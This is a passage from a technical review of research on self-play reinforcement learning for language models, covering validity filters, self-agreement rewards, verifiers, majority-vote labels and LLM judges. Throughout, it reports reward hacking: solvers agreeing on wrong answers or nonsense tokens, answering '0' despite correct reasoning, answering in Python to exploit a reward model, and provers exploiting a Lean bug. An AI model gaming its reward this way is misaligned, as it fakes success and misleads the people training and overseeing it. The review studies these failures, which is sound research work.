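Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, compared the effects of the filter and the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both generator and solver for up to 700 steps. The generator wrote Python programs with inputs, and the solver predicted the outputs. The filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, every proposal the system could parse went into the training pool.

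The solver had one of two rewards. The grounded reward is 1 if its answer matches the program's real output and 0 otherwise. The self-agreement reward ignores the real output. The solver answers each problem 16 times, and each answer earns the fraction of attempts that gave the same answer. If ten attempts give 54 and six give 72, each 54 earns 0.625 and each 72 earns 0.375. This resembles a majority-vote label, except that minority answers still earn some reward.

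In both versions, the generator's reward was 1 − s, where s is the solve rate over eight fresh attempts. An attempt counts as solved in the grounded version if its answer matches the real output, and in the other version if its answer matches the output the generator claimed when it wrote the problem. The generator could raise its reward in the second version by claiming false outputs, since the solver's correct answers would then count as failures.

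Complications in Python, such as unstable outputs and the model's existing knowledge of the language, might explain a collapse. Pu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on a twin task without them, using a made-up language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, MAX(x, ADD(x, y)) equals 5 when x is 2 and y is 3. An expression always evaluates to a single whole number unless it divides by zero, in which case it has no value. The twin task's filter accepts an expression only if it has a value at each of 25 test points.

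They ran seven of the eight possible combinations, leaving out the one that combined the filter, a grounded solver, and a generator scored on its own claims. The table shows accuracy at predicting outputs on held-out problems.

| Generator's reward uses | Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Real output | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
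| Real output | Self-agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Self-agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Self-agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Self-agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Every run with the filter reached at least 0.67 on Python, and every run without it fell to 0.007 or lower. The same split appeared on two other kinds of test, predicting inputs and writing code. The choice of reward changed the result by only 0.04 when the filter was on.

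Self-agreement worked, surprisingly, even though the solver was never told whether an answer was right. Some of the rise in accuracy from 0.14 may come from learning to present answers in the expected form. Chen and colleagues found that a reward for format alone produced most of their gain on linear equations, but Pu and colleagues did not run this control. The gains were much smaller on the twin, where the model started at 0.53. They are also uncertain, because each accuracy was measured on 150 problems and has a standard error of about 0.04.

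### Why the unfiltered runs failed

With the self-agreement reward, the solver can earn the maximum by giving the same answer every time. If most attempts at a problem agree on a wrong answer, training makes that answer more common, until all 16 attempts give it and earn a reward of 1. All the advantages are then zero, so training stops changing the solver. Pu and colleagues tracked this by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its self-agreement reward. Without the filter, the difference rose to about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the solver agreed with itself almost perfectly and was almost always wrong. With the filter and a generator scored on its own claims, the difference stayed near zero.

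This is reward hacking by the solver, and the bad problems encourage it. The researchers suggest that agreement is easiest to reach on problems with ambiguous outputs, so those problems earn more reward than clear ones. But the self-agreement runs also collapsed on the twin, which has no ambiguous outputs, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. Unfiltered proposals on the twin can include expressions with no value, and the solver can agree on an answer to those just as easily.

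The grounded runs failed on Python for a different reason. Without the filter, the generator wrote programs whose output depended on set order, decimal formatting or side effects. If the stored answer to the question about the three colors is "green", a solver that answers "red" gets no reward, although "red" is equally valid. As such programs fill the pool, the reward becomes less informative. The generator's reward also favors these programs, because unpredictable output lowers the solve rate and the formula 1 − s, as Pu and colleagues state it, has no exception for problems that the solver always fails.

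Random marks explain why the solver stopped learning, but not why it fell from 0.14 to nearly zero. The experiments don't isolate that part.

On the twin, the grounded runs without a filter ended at 0.50 and 0.58, close to where they started (0.53). The interpreter gives every valid expression a single value, so the answer keys were right even without the filter. Expressions without a value presumably wasted training steps but didn't teach the solver anything false.

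This makes the contrast between filter and reward less sharp than it looks. A grounded reward compares an answer with a key, but if a program's output varies between runs, the key is just the output of one run. On Python, the filter made the keys reliable, so removing it also broke the supposedly grounded reward.

When the solver was rewarded for self-agreement and no filter was used, the Python run collapsed faster if the generator's reward used real outputs than if it used claimed ones, even though real outputs gave the generator better information. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They reason that a generator scored on real outputs writes clean, well-structured programs, so the solver's attempts converge quickly, but nothing in the self-agreement reward makes them converge on the right answer.

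That explanation is plausible but not well established, because the comparison rests on one pair of Python runs that both ended near zero. On the twin, the solver ended at 0.38 with the better-informed generator and 0.18 with the other. It is also unclear why real outputs would lead the generator to write clean programs in this run but ambiguous ones when the solver's reward was also grounded.

Pu and colleagues conclude that what enters training matters more than how the pipeline scores it. Their results support this for one 4-billion-parameter model, two rewards for each role and problems about predicting outputs. They did not test a reward based on measured learning or a quality score like the one in Self-Guided Self-Play. Sundaram and colleagues rewarded their generator for the solver's improvement, and it helped a struggling solver even though two-thirds of its answer keys were wrong.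 Bad problems therefore do not ruin every kind of training, although they ruined all four of Pu and colleagues' Python runs.

### Letting some bad problems through

Because real filters make mistakes, Pu and colleagues tested how many bad problems a training run can tolerate. They added a randomly chosen fraction ε of the failing programs to the pool, along with all the passing ones, and tried seven values of ε from 0 to 1. They used self-agreement for the solver and claimed outputs for the generator.

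At a leak of only 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training problems had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on held-out output problems barely changed, falling from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 at a leak of 20%, but dropped to 0.004 at 40%.

An average over a mixed set of tests hid most of this damage. At a leak of 40%, the average was 0.329, slightly above the 0.313 measured before training. A team with only this run might have concluded that training had helped a little, but comparing it with the strict-filter run, which scored 0.619, would have shown that something was wrong.

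The gap between reward and accuracy gave a much earlier warning, but measuring it requires the true answers, and teams usually use self-agreement because they don't have them. They could still mark a small sample by hand.

Youden's index J measures how well a filter separates good cases from bad ones. It is the share of good cases that the filter accepts minus the share of bad cases that it accepts. A perfect filter scores 1, and a filter that accepts everything scores 0. This filter accepts every good program, so J = 1 − ε, where ε is the share of bad programs it accepts. When ε is 40%, J is 0.6. Pu and colleagues compare this with a theorem by Rad and colleagues, under which training with an unreliable grader makes a model worse only when J is below zero. By that standard, this filter should have been safe.

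The theorem assumes a fixed set of problems, but here the generator can change the proportion of invalid problems that reach the filter. In an invented example, 80 of 100 proposals are valid, and the filter admits all of those and 40% of the invalid ones. It then lets in 8 invalid problems, which are 9% of the 88 admitted. If the generator drifts until only 20 proposals are valid, the same filter lets in 32 invalid problems, which are 62% of the 52 admitted. J is 0.6 in both cases. The theorem also concerns errors in marking answers, while this filter makes errors in admitting problems, so the two values of J don't measure quite the same thing.

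Pu and colleagues also tried introducing the leak later, training with the strict filter for 150 steps and then switching to a 5% leak. Accuracy stayed close to that of the strict run until step 400, but by step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which a 5% leak from the start ended at 0.668. The most likely explanation is that single runs vary a lot, which would also make the exact leak rate at which training collapses uncertain. The fall from 0.651 to 0.004 is too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

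The strict filter gave the best accuracy of all the leak rates, but late in training fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that problems suit the solver's level, not to the validity check. Loosening that check enlarged the pool only after the solver had collapsed.

### Putting the filter into the reward

In the formulas of *Survive or Collapse*, the filter controls what the solver trains on but does not affect the generator's reward. A generator can then go on earning rewards for problems that the filter throws away. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, remove that incentive by multiplying the two:

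generator's reward = V × (1 − 2|s − 1/2|)

V is 1 for a valid problem and 0 for an invalid one, and s is the solve rate. They argue that the difficulty term alone often leads the generator to write ill-posed or unsolvable problems, because they look difficult. Multiplying by V gives these problems zero reward if the filter recognizes them as invalid.

The main experiments concern tool calling, in which the solver must choose a software function and fill in its arguments. The generator writes some problems using a "skill", which is a reusable package of instructions, examples and checking code for one type of problem. The system revises its collection of skills during training. To be valid, a problem must have the required format and pass its skill's checks, and the solver's majority answer must match the generator's answer key. Problems written without a skill skip the skill's checks.

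Suppose the solver attempts a problem ten times. If six answers match the key and four agree on something else, the problem is valid, s is 0.6 and the reward is 0.8. If five match the key and five agree on something else, there is no single majority answer, so the reward is zero. The ambiguous question about trees along a path earned the full reward under *R-Zero*'s formula when the solver split evenly, but it would earn nothing here. It would still earn 0.8 if the solver split six to four and the generator's key agreed with the six.

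Under this condition, the filter rejects a sound problem with a correct key when six of ten attempts make the same mistake, even though the solver could have learned from it. The filter also accepts a wrong key when most attempts share the error, which is a real danger because both roles start from the same model. For their second task, logic puzzles, Huang and colleagues used a program to check answers instead.

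The method improved all five models tested. The average tool-calling score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 60.2 to 66.7, compared with 64.1 for ordinary self-play that discarded invalid problems but used no skills. Ministral-3-8B rose from 20.7 to 63.6, while ordinary self-play left it at 20.8. Huang and colleagues explain that Ministral could hardly write a valid problem without help, so filtering alone left almost nothing to train on.

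These comparisons measure the value of the skills more than the value of the filter. The argument for including V in the reward is sound, but the experiments don't show how much V contributes, because no published ablation (a version with one component removed) keeps the skills and removes V.

V also doesn't measure the quality of a valid problem. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) faced this issue in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* with optimization problems, which ask for the best value of some quantity under a set of constraints. "Maximize 3x + 2y, where x is at most 4 and y is at most 5" is valid and has the answer 22, but each variable can be maximized separately. Adding "x + y is at most 6" forces a trade-off between them and changes the answer to 16.

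Jiang and colleagues' reward multiplies a validity check by a score for correct code and a score for structure. To be valid, a problem must be feasible, bounded and solvable by optimization software. The structure score penalizes duplicated parts and favors constraints that link variables to one another. When they replaced this reward with 1 for a correct problem and 0 otherwise, the average over six benchmarks fell from 81.6% to 76.7%. Checking validity alone therefore did not give the best results, although good structure is easier to define for optimization problems than for most other subjects.

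### What formal verification guarantees

*Propose, Solve, Verify* claims that formal verification provides a "sound, non-exploitable training signal". The generator writes specifications for Rust programs, and the solver writes programs with the annotations needed for a proof. The Verus verifier checks them, and the solver trains only on programs that pass. When the solver trained on all its programs instead, accuracy on the MBPP benchmark fell from 25.3% to 11.3%.

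A verifier is sound if it accepts only programs that satisfy the specification. Unit tests don't guarantee this, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. But soundness takes the specification as given. If every program satisfies the specification, the verifier is sound no matter which programs it accepts.

Omitting one condition can spoil a specification. In the paper's example of a good specification, a function that finds the largest element of a list must return a value that is at least as large as every element and that also occurs in the list. Without the second condition, Verus would correctly accept a program that always returns 2,147,483,647, the largest number that its output type can hold.

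The filter in *Propose, Solve, Verify* would not reject that weakened specification. It attaches the specification to an empty function, marks the function as trusted so that Verus doesn't check it, and sees whether Verus reports an error. The paper describes this as a test of syntax and logical consistency, but a specification with contradictory assumptions about its input would also pass, because Verus doesn't have to prove anything at that stage. The filter rejected about 52% of the distinct specifications, which saved computing time but did not improve the training data. Leaving it out made no difference to accuracy, because the solver could never have solved the specifications that the filter removed.

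Training is less likely to exploit this gap than in some other pipelines, because the generator's weights never change. Weak specifications could still spread by imitation, since the generator's prompt contains twelve earlier specifications, each labeled by how often the solver succeeded. The solver would nearly always satisfy a weak specification, which would then be labeled "easy" and could appear in the prompt as an example of an easy problem. None of the ablations measures how often this happened. The solver did improve on benchmarks derived from human-written problems, so many of the specifications must have been useful.

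Even the narrower claim, that the solver cannot get a wrong program past the verifier, depends on the software having no loopholes. Verus accepts a command to assume a false statement, after which it will verify anything, so a pipeline has to forbid that command in the solver's programs. Before version 4.20.0, Lean had a bug that let a search command report success without a complete proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover trained with reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. They warn that such provers will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. The three proofs show that a prover can come across a loophole, but they don't show that the reward taught it to look for one.

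### How common empty specifications and theorems are

Programs can pass verification at a high rate when their specifications require almost nothing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes programs in Dafny before converting them to Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it found that Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any "ensures" line, which states what the output must satisfy. For the others, Dafny checked matters such as whether the program always finishes, but not whether it returned the right output.

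This result reflects the pipeline more than the model, because the example in the prompt had no "ensures" line and Claude was following the format it had been shown. Vempaty and colleagues object to measuring success by the acceptance rate, not to the method itself. In their own pipeline, each specification must define what counts as a correct output, and the program's "ensures" lines must refer to that definition. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests.

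Those failures suggest that specifications are more often too weak than completely empty. *Re:Form* (2025) found the same pattern in a smaller model, which had 3 billion parameters and was trained with reinforcement learning to write Dafny code and specifications. Of the 115 failures the paper examined, the specification was too weak in 60, the verifier could not complete the proof in 51, and the specification was trivial in only 4. At least in these failures, then, the model rarely wrote trivial specifications to make verification easy. The researchers could recognize a weak specification by comparing it with a reference version, but a self-play pipeline has no reference for a problem that its generator has invented.

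Weak specifications can look reasonable. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a problem that asks for pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6, which share the factor 3. A filter that looks for specifications satisfied by every program would have missed this one, because the specification does reject some wrong outputs.

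Negative tests can catch such mistakes if someone supplies a wrong answer that exposes them. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) shows three specifications that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for the same method. One was too weak, one was too strong and one was correct. Dafny verified the method against all three, and only the tests revealed the two mistakes. A generator could write its own tests, but they may contain the same misunderstanding as its specification. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) found that models asked to add checks to correct programs often wrote checks that faulty programs also passed, such as one that the length of a list is at least zero.

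Theorems with no content are easier to filter because many follow a few patterns. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of graduate algebra problems translated into Lean, searches for eleven suspicious patterns, including theorems that conclude only "True", theorems of the form "P or not P", and theorems about a concept that the translation has defined as "True". Lean accepts all of these. Another approach is to check whether a standard automatic proof command can prove the theorem unaided. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tried this on 24 theorems and flagged six, including 2 + 2 = 4 and a statement about even numbers that a language model had written when asked for an original theorem.

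In the largest audit, Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for more serious faults by running automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample or a contradiction among the assumptions. Half of the 398 were statements in a single benchmark that had been entered as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The versions also overlap, so these counts don't give an error rate. Nobody had trained a generator to produce these benchmarks, so the faults are ordinary errors that reviewers missed rather than exploits.

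Language models can help find faults that automatic checks miss, but they raise many false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to look for six kinds of error in 92 theorems, it found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. The theorems came mostly from reported errors and corrections, so the share of correct warnings would probably be lower on a typical collection. A training pipeline can discard several sound problems for each faulty one if its generator can easily write more. For a benchmark of a few hundred problems, someone would have to check the warnings.

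## Grading answers that no program can check

Executors and proof checkers can grade only problems whose answers a program can compute or verify. For other questions, a training pipeline can take a vote among the solver's own attempts, copy the answer from a document, or use a language model as a judge. Some recent methods reward a change in the solver's behavior instead of grading its answers. With any of these methods, a solver can earn reward for a wrong or useless answer.

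### Majority-vote labels in R-Zero

*R-Zero* trains two copies of the same base model, a generator and a solver. In each round, the generator trains for five steps with a reward for questions the solver answers inconsistently and a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. It then writes 8,000 mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most frequent answer becomes the answer key. A question enters the training set if three to seven of the ten answers match the key. The solver then trains on this set for 15 steps.

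The paper describes this filter as quality control, because low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or its answer key is unreliable. That makes sense for questions with only one or two matching answers, but the filter also discards questions with eight or more, which usually have the most reliable keys. It can let into the training set a question with three matching answers and seven that all differ. It can also let in the ambiguous question about trees along a path, if five answers are 10 and five are 11.

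When the answer key is wrong, training penalizes correct answers. The solver makes five attempts at each question during training. If three repeat the mistake that became the key and two are correct, GRPO gives each mistaken attempt an advantage of +0.82 and each correct one −1.22, so the correct answer becomes less likely.

To estimate how many answer keys were right, the researchers sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. A second check sampled 500 questions, used Gemini's answers instead, and covered a fourth round. The table shows both estimates for a 4-billion-parameter model, along with its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks.

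| Solver's training steps | Keys correct, by GPT-4o | Keys correct, by Gemini | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 42.58 |
| 15 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.06 |
| 30 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.44 |
| 45 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.07 |
| 60 | not measured | 42.2% | 46.52 |

Both estimates fall in every round. By the third round they differ by 14 points, which is more than sampling error alone can explain. If GPT-4o makes some of the same mistakes as the solver, the estimates in its column are too high.

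The solver from the first round got 59% of that round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's, a drop the paper attributes to harder questions. Ambiguous questions would produce the same pattern. When a question has two defensible answers, GPT-4o gives one of them, and the solver gets no credit for giving the other.

Despite the wrong answer keys, the solver improved for three rounds. Its best score, 49.07, was about the same as the 48.99 the base model reached when trained on human-written problems with correct answers. Its average on three general reasoning benchmarks also rose, from 26.3 to 31.2, even though all the training questions were about mathematics.

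Much of the improvement came without training the generator. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.6 before training, 52.1 after training on questions from an untrained generator, and 53.7 with the full method. The untrained generator's questions therefore produced about two-thirds of the full gain, compared with only about a third for the 4-billion-parameter model.

The researchers removed other parts of the method, one at a time. Without the penalty for repetition, the smaller model lost 3.3 points on mathematics, about half of its gain. Without the three-to-seven filter, it lost only 1.7 points on mathematics, but its general average fell to 26.7, almost back to where it started. They say the filter keeps out ambiguous and ill-posed questions. It also keeps out easy questions, and this experiment can't show which exclusion matters more.

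### What caused R-Zero's decline

The smaller model's score fell by 2.5 points in the fourth round, when most of the keys were wrong, judging by Gemini's answers. *R-Zero* argues that the wrong keys were not the main cause, because no single level of key accuracy marks the point where training becomes harmful. The smallest of the three models it compares, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round, when 70.6% of its keys were right. The 4-billion-parameter model was still improving in the third round, when 48.8% of its keys were right. The paper suggests a more general kind of collapse, in which a model that trains only on its own output loses variety or amplifies its biases.

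The comparison is weaker than it looks. The smallest model first declined in the second round, when only 53.4% of its keys were right, but that decline was 0.2 points and could be noise. Its clear fall, of 2.1 points, came in the third round, when 50.8% of its keys were right. The 1.7-billion-parameter model also fell in the third round, with 52.2% of its keys right. Every clear fall therefore happened when about half the keys or fewer were right, and larger models may just tolerate somewhat more errors. The best evidence for the paper's view is that the 1.7-billion-parameter model regained 1.2 points in the fourth round, although its keys were even less accurate by then.

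Correcting the answer keys in the later rounds while leaving the questions unchanged could settle this. If the scores still fell, the questions would be at fault. The paper doesn't report such an experiment, but it does report what happened when one model with a single set of weights played both roles. By the third round only 32.6% of the keys were right, and the score had been falling since the first. The researchers suspect that a model becomes overconfident about questions it wrote itself. The result is consistent with bad keys causing the decline, but sharing weights also changes much else about the training.

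Damage may also begin before it shows in the score. After each round, the researchers trained a copy of the 4-billion-parameter solver further on human-written problems with correct answers. The copies from the first, second and third rounds scored 50.6, 51.3 and 49.6. The third round raised the solver's own score slightly but seems to have left it a worse starting point for further training. The 8-billion-parameter model showed no such drop. Each figure appears to come from a single run.

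The main results for R-Zero come from the end of the third round, when the 4-billion-parameter model peaked. A team would need test questions with known answers to know when to stop, even though the training uses none.

### Collapse without a generator

Training on majority votes can also collapse when people wrote all the problems. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on three collections of human-written problems. For each problem, they used the most frequent of the model's 32 answers as the answer key.

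On two of the collections, training this way matched training on the correct answers in best accuracy on held-out competition problems. On the third, a set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, the model reached about 75% of the accuracy it achieved with correct answers. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers continued to improve. The same thing happened on one of the other collections when training ran for more than two passes through the data.

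The collapse coincided with a sudden jump in the reward. When Shafayat and colleagues read the model's outputs, they found strings of nearly random tokens that ended in the same final answer whatever the question was. This is the same reward hacking as in Pu and colleagues' unfiltered self-agreement runs, but it occurred without faulty questions, because a model can always produce matching answers by ignoring the question.

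A model can game its reward even when it has worked out the right answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a 3-billion-parameter model that had trained on majority votes for 846 steps. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward. A judge that read only the reasoning would have found little wrong with either response.

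A standard result in reinforcement learning helps to explain the early gains. Suppose the solver gives its favorite answer with probability p, and only that answer earns a reward of 1. Training usually also charges the model for moving away from its starting point, with a weight β. The policy that does best under this combined objective gives the favorite answer with probability

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

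With β = 0.5, a favorite answer that starts at 40% ends at 83%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states a stronger result, that the probability of the favorite answer converges to 1 as training continues.

This can raise average accuracy without teaching the solver anything new. Suppose the solver gets one problem right 60% of the time and another right 30% of the time, and gives the same wrong answer to the second problem half the time. Its average accuracy is 45%. If training makes it always give its most common answer to each problem, its average rises to 50% because it always gets the first problem right, even though it now always gets the second wrong.

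He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call this effect sharpening. They argue that it underlies every reward computed from a model's confidence or the agreement among its answers, and every such method they tested showed the same rise and fall. The timing of the fall depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its accuracy, and engineering choices made little difference. They suggest measuring how many steps pass before a model collapses to predict, with little compute, how much it would gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers.

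Sharpening alone would leave accuracy at the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is right. It doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to every problem. That happens only if what the model learns on some problems carries over to others, which may be why the size of the problem set matters. He et al. report that training on small sets avoided collapse even when all the initial majority answers were wrong. Self-play lacks this protection if the generator keeps supplying new questions.

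A strict validity filter may help. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, a solver rewarded for agreeing with itself did not collapse while the filter was on. The simplest precaution, which Shafayat and colleagues recommend, is to test the model regularly on a small set of problems with known answers and stop training when accuracy peaks.

He and colleagues also tried having the model verify its answers, which can be easier than producing them. For instance, substituting a proposed solution into an equation takes less work than solving it. Training with this reward kept improving the model without the usual collapse, although they call the evidence preliminary.

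Improvement early in a run doesn't prove that the votes carry useful information. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unclear when training without labels works, and cites research in which models improved through spurious rewards or contamination.

### Answers taken from documents

Liu and colleagues say that self-play without outside information stalls because errors in the questions and answer keys build up as the model trains on them, and because the generator can't ask about anything the solver doesn't already know. Their method, SPICE, addresses both problems by drawing its questions and answer keys from documents that the solver never sees. Each question is either multiple choice with four options or asks for a short answer, such as a number or an expression, so a program can compare the solver's answer with the key.

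The training used 20,000 documents about mathematics and general subjects. It raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average over eleven benchmarks from 35.8% to 44.9%, compared with 39.5% for the same model trained with R-Zero. In an experiment that removed the documents, the score was 40.7% without them and 43.9% with them.

SPICE rewards its generator differently from R-Zero, which could explain part of its 5.4-point lead. When Liu and colleagues put R-Zero's reward into SPICE, the average fell only to 43.6%. Most of the lead must therefore come from something else, probably the documents.

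The documents may help as much by supplying subject matter as by supplying correct answers. With mathematics documents alone, the model averaged 53.4% on mathematics and 29.8% on general reasoning. With general documents alone, it averaged 44.4% and 37.0%. The model learned more about whatever the documents covered, which would happen even if the answer keys were no better than R-Zero's. Liu and colleagues don't report in their main results how many of the answer keys were correct.

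A document can't guarantee a correct key, because the generator still has to write a question that the key answers. Early in training it wrote questions about facts stated in the text, such as the diameter of the Moon. Later it wrote questions that took several steps. One of these describes a moon the size of ours that orbits at 374,000 kilometers and exactly covers a star the size of the Sun, and asks how far away the star is. The key is 149,600,000 kilometers, the document's figure for the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and it is right to within 0.1%. But the passage shown from the document doesn't give the moon's distance, so the generator had to find a figure that fits. If it had written 187,000 kilometers instead, the correct answer would have been 74,800,000 kilometers, another of the four options, and the key would have been wrong even though it came straight from the document.

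The method counts a question as valid if it has the right format and a program can parse it. The generator is instructed to write questions that someone could answer without the document, but the reward doesn't enforce this. A question such as "Which sample did the researchers test last?" leaves the solver guessing among four options and could get the generator a high reward, as guessing games could in *Absolute Zero*. Liu and colleagues don't report that this happened, and the solver's gains on outside benchmarks suggest that most of the questions were useful.

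Documents can also be mistaken or out of date, and an answer key copied from one has the same errors. For some tasks, such as writing a poem or giving advice, no document contains the answer.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Language models are the usual graders for open-ended tasks because they can judge almost any response, but they can also accept responses that contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gave judges ten short responses that made no attempt at the problem and measured how often each judge marked them correct. GPT-4o accepted some responses containing only punctuation up to 35% of the time. When the response was just a stock phrase for introducing reasoning, two open models with about 70 billion parameters accepted it 60% to 90% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 made such errors too. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may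 not hold for current judges.

During training, even the lower of these error rates would be a serious problem. Suppose a solver gets a hard problem right 10% of the time, and the judge accepts an empty response 35% of the time. An empty response then earns 3.5 times the average reward of a real attempt. If the solver ever produces one by chance, reinforcement learning will make such responses more common. Their advantage grows as problems get harder, and in self-play the generator's reward keeps pushing the difficulty up.

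The researchers also trained their own judges, which were far more resistant to these ten responses than the general-purpose models. The weakness is therefore not inherent in using a language model as a grader. But a judge that resists a fixed list of known tricks may still accept others, and a solver in training tries many thousands of responses and keeps whatever works.

### Reward models and checklists

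Some judges give a score instead of a verdict. One example is a reward model, a network trained to score responses by predicting which ones people will prefer. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used one to grade self-play on open-ended instructions. A single 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the instructions and responded to them. It received the reward model's score for its responses and the negative of their average score for its instructions, so it was rewarded for writing instructions that led to poor responses.

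In some runs, this degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call adversarial nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most instructions in Python, even when they had nothing to do with programming. The reward model evidently gave high scores to code, and because its weights never changed, the solver could exploit this weakness for as long as training continued.

As a remedy, Kuba and colleagues added a second score from a frozen copy of the original Llama model, which gives the instruction and response one point for each of seven criteria they meet. Two criteria concern the instruction, such as whether it is clear and specific. The other five concern the response, including whether it covers the core of the question, is concise and well organized, and has a style the user will probably like. Both the solver and the generator receive this score on top of their original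 rewards. Kuba and colleagues say that training could then continue effectively indefinitely, but they publish no results from a long run.

They measured how often each trained model's responses beat those of the original model on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. A model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on existing instructions won 40.9% of the comparisons. Further training by self-play raised this to 43.1% with the checklist score and lowered it to 40.0% without it. (The original model would beat itself a third of the time, because the benchmark also counts ties.)

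These figures provide little evidence about whether the checklist stops the solver from answering in Python, because that exploit appeared with an older reward model, and Kuba and colleagues had switched to a better one before running these comparisons. They note that with the older model, higher rewards did not lead to better AlpacaEval results for any training method. Replacing the reward model may have mattered more than adding the checklist.

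Solvers can also game a checklist, or rubric, by meeting its criteria without giving a good answer. None of the seven criteria requires the response to be true. In one of the published examples, the trained solver explains how to build a submarine that can dive to 100 meters. Its response has neat headings and a materials list, but it gives the pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when the real figure is about 11 times. A grader that followed the checklist literally could still give this response most of the points.

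The checklist also changes the generator's reward, which is now the average checklist score minus the average score from the reward model. The reward is therefore highest when the checklist scores responses well above the reward model. On a common scale, an instruction whose responses average 6 from the checklist and 3 from the reward model gives the generator a reward of 3, while one whose responses average 6 from both gives it 0. A large gap might mean that the instruction is clear but difficult, which is the kind the method is meant to produce. It might also mean that one of the graders is wrong about that kind of instruction, and the generator would then write more instructions like it.

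The generated instructions drifted towards the impossible. After 500 iterations, one asked how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,500, another asked for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters. Kuba and colleagues think the emphasis on orderly, structured text explains why the model got worse at the part of AlpacaEval that consists of ordinary users' questions to a chatbot.

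Freezing the copy used as the judge at least keeps the grading standard fixed. If the judge trained along with the solver, both could drift towards responses that only that judge would rate highly. *J-Zero* (2026) proposes developing the generator, solver and judge together, so it would need another safeguard against this drift.

### Rewards without a judge

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, try to do without a judge in training. Their generator writes a request together with a short hint for answering it. The solver (which they call the Generator) first answers without the hint. The method then measures how much less probable that same answer becomes when the solver can see the hint. For an answer a with T tokens, a request q and a hint h, the measure is

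δ = (1/T) Σ [log P(aₜ | q, earlier tokens) − log P(aₜ | q, h, earlier tokens)],

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. A δ of 0.05, which is typical of the pairs they trained on, means that the hint makes each token about 5% less probable on average.

The generator's reward is δ minus two penalties, one for hints longer than 200 characters and one for requests that resemble others in the batch. The solver then answers each request again with the hint, and trains to prefer the hinted answer over its original one. This is meant to teach it to answer as if it had been given the hint.

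δ measures how much the hint changes the answer, which isn't the same as how much the hint improves it. Huang and colleagues argue that δ is large only if the request is difficult and the hint supplies something the solver lacks, but an easy request and a hint that adds no knowledge can also produce a large δ. Suppose the request is "Explain why the sky is blue" and the hint is "Reply in Latin." The hint makes the English answer extremely unlikely, so δ is very large. A false hint would also produce a large δ if the solver's answer followed it. The method would then train the solver to prefer the Latin answer, or the false one, because it assumes that the hinted answer is always better.

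Their theoretical guarantee depends on the same assumption. They prove that the solver's performance comes within a certain distance of the optimum, but that distance includes a term for the noise from pairs in which the hinted answer is worse. The proof shows that the method works if such pairs are rare enough, but gives no reason to expect that they will be.

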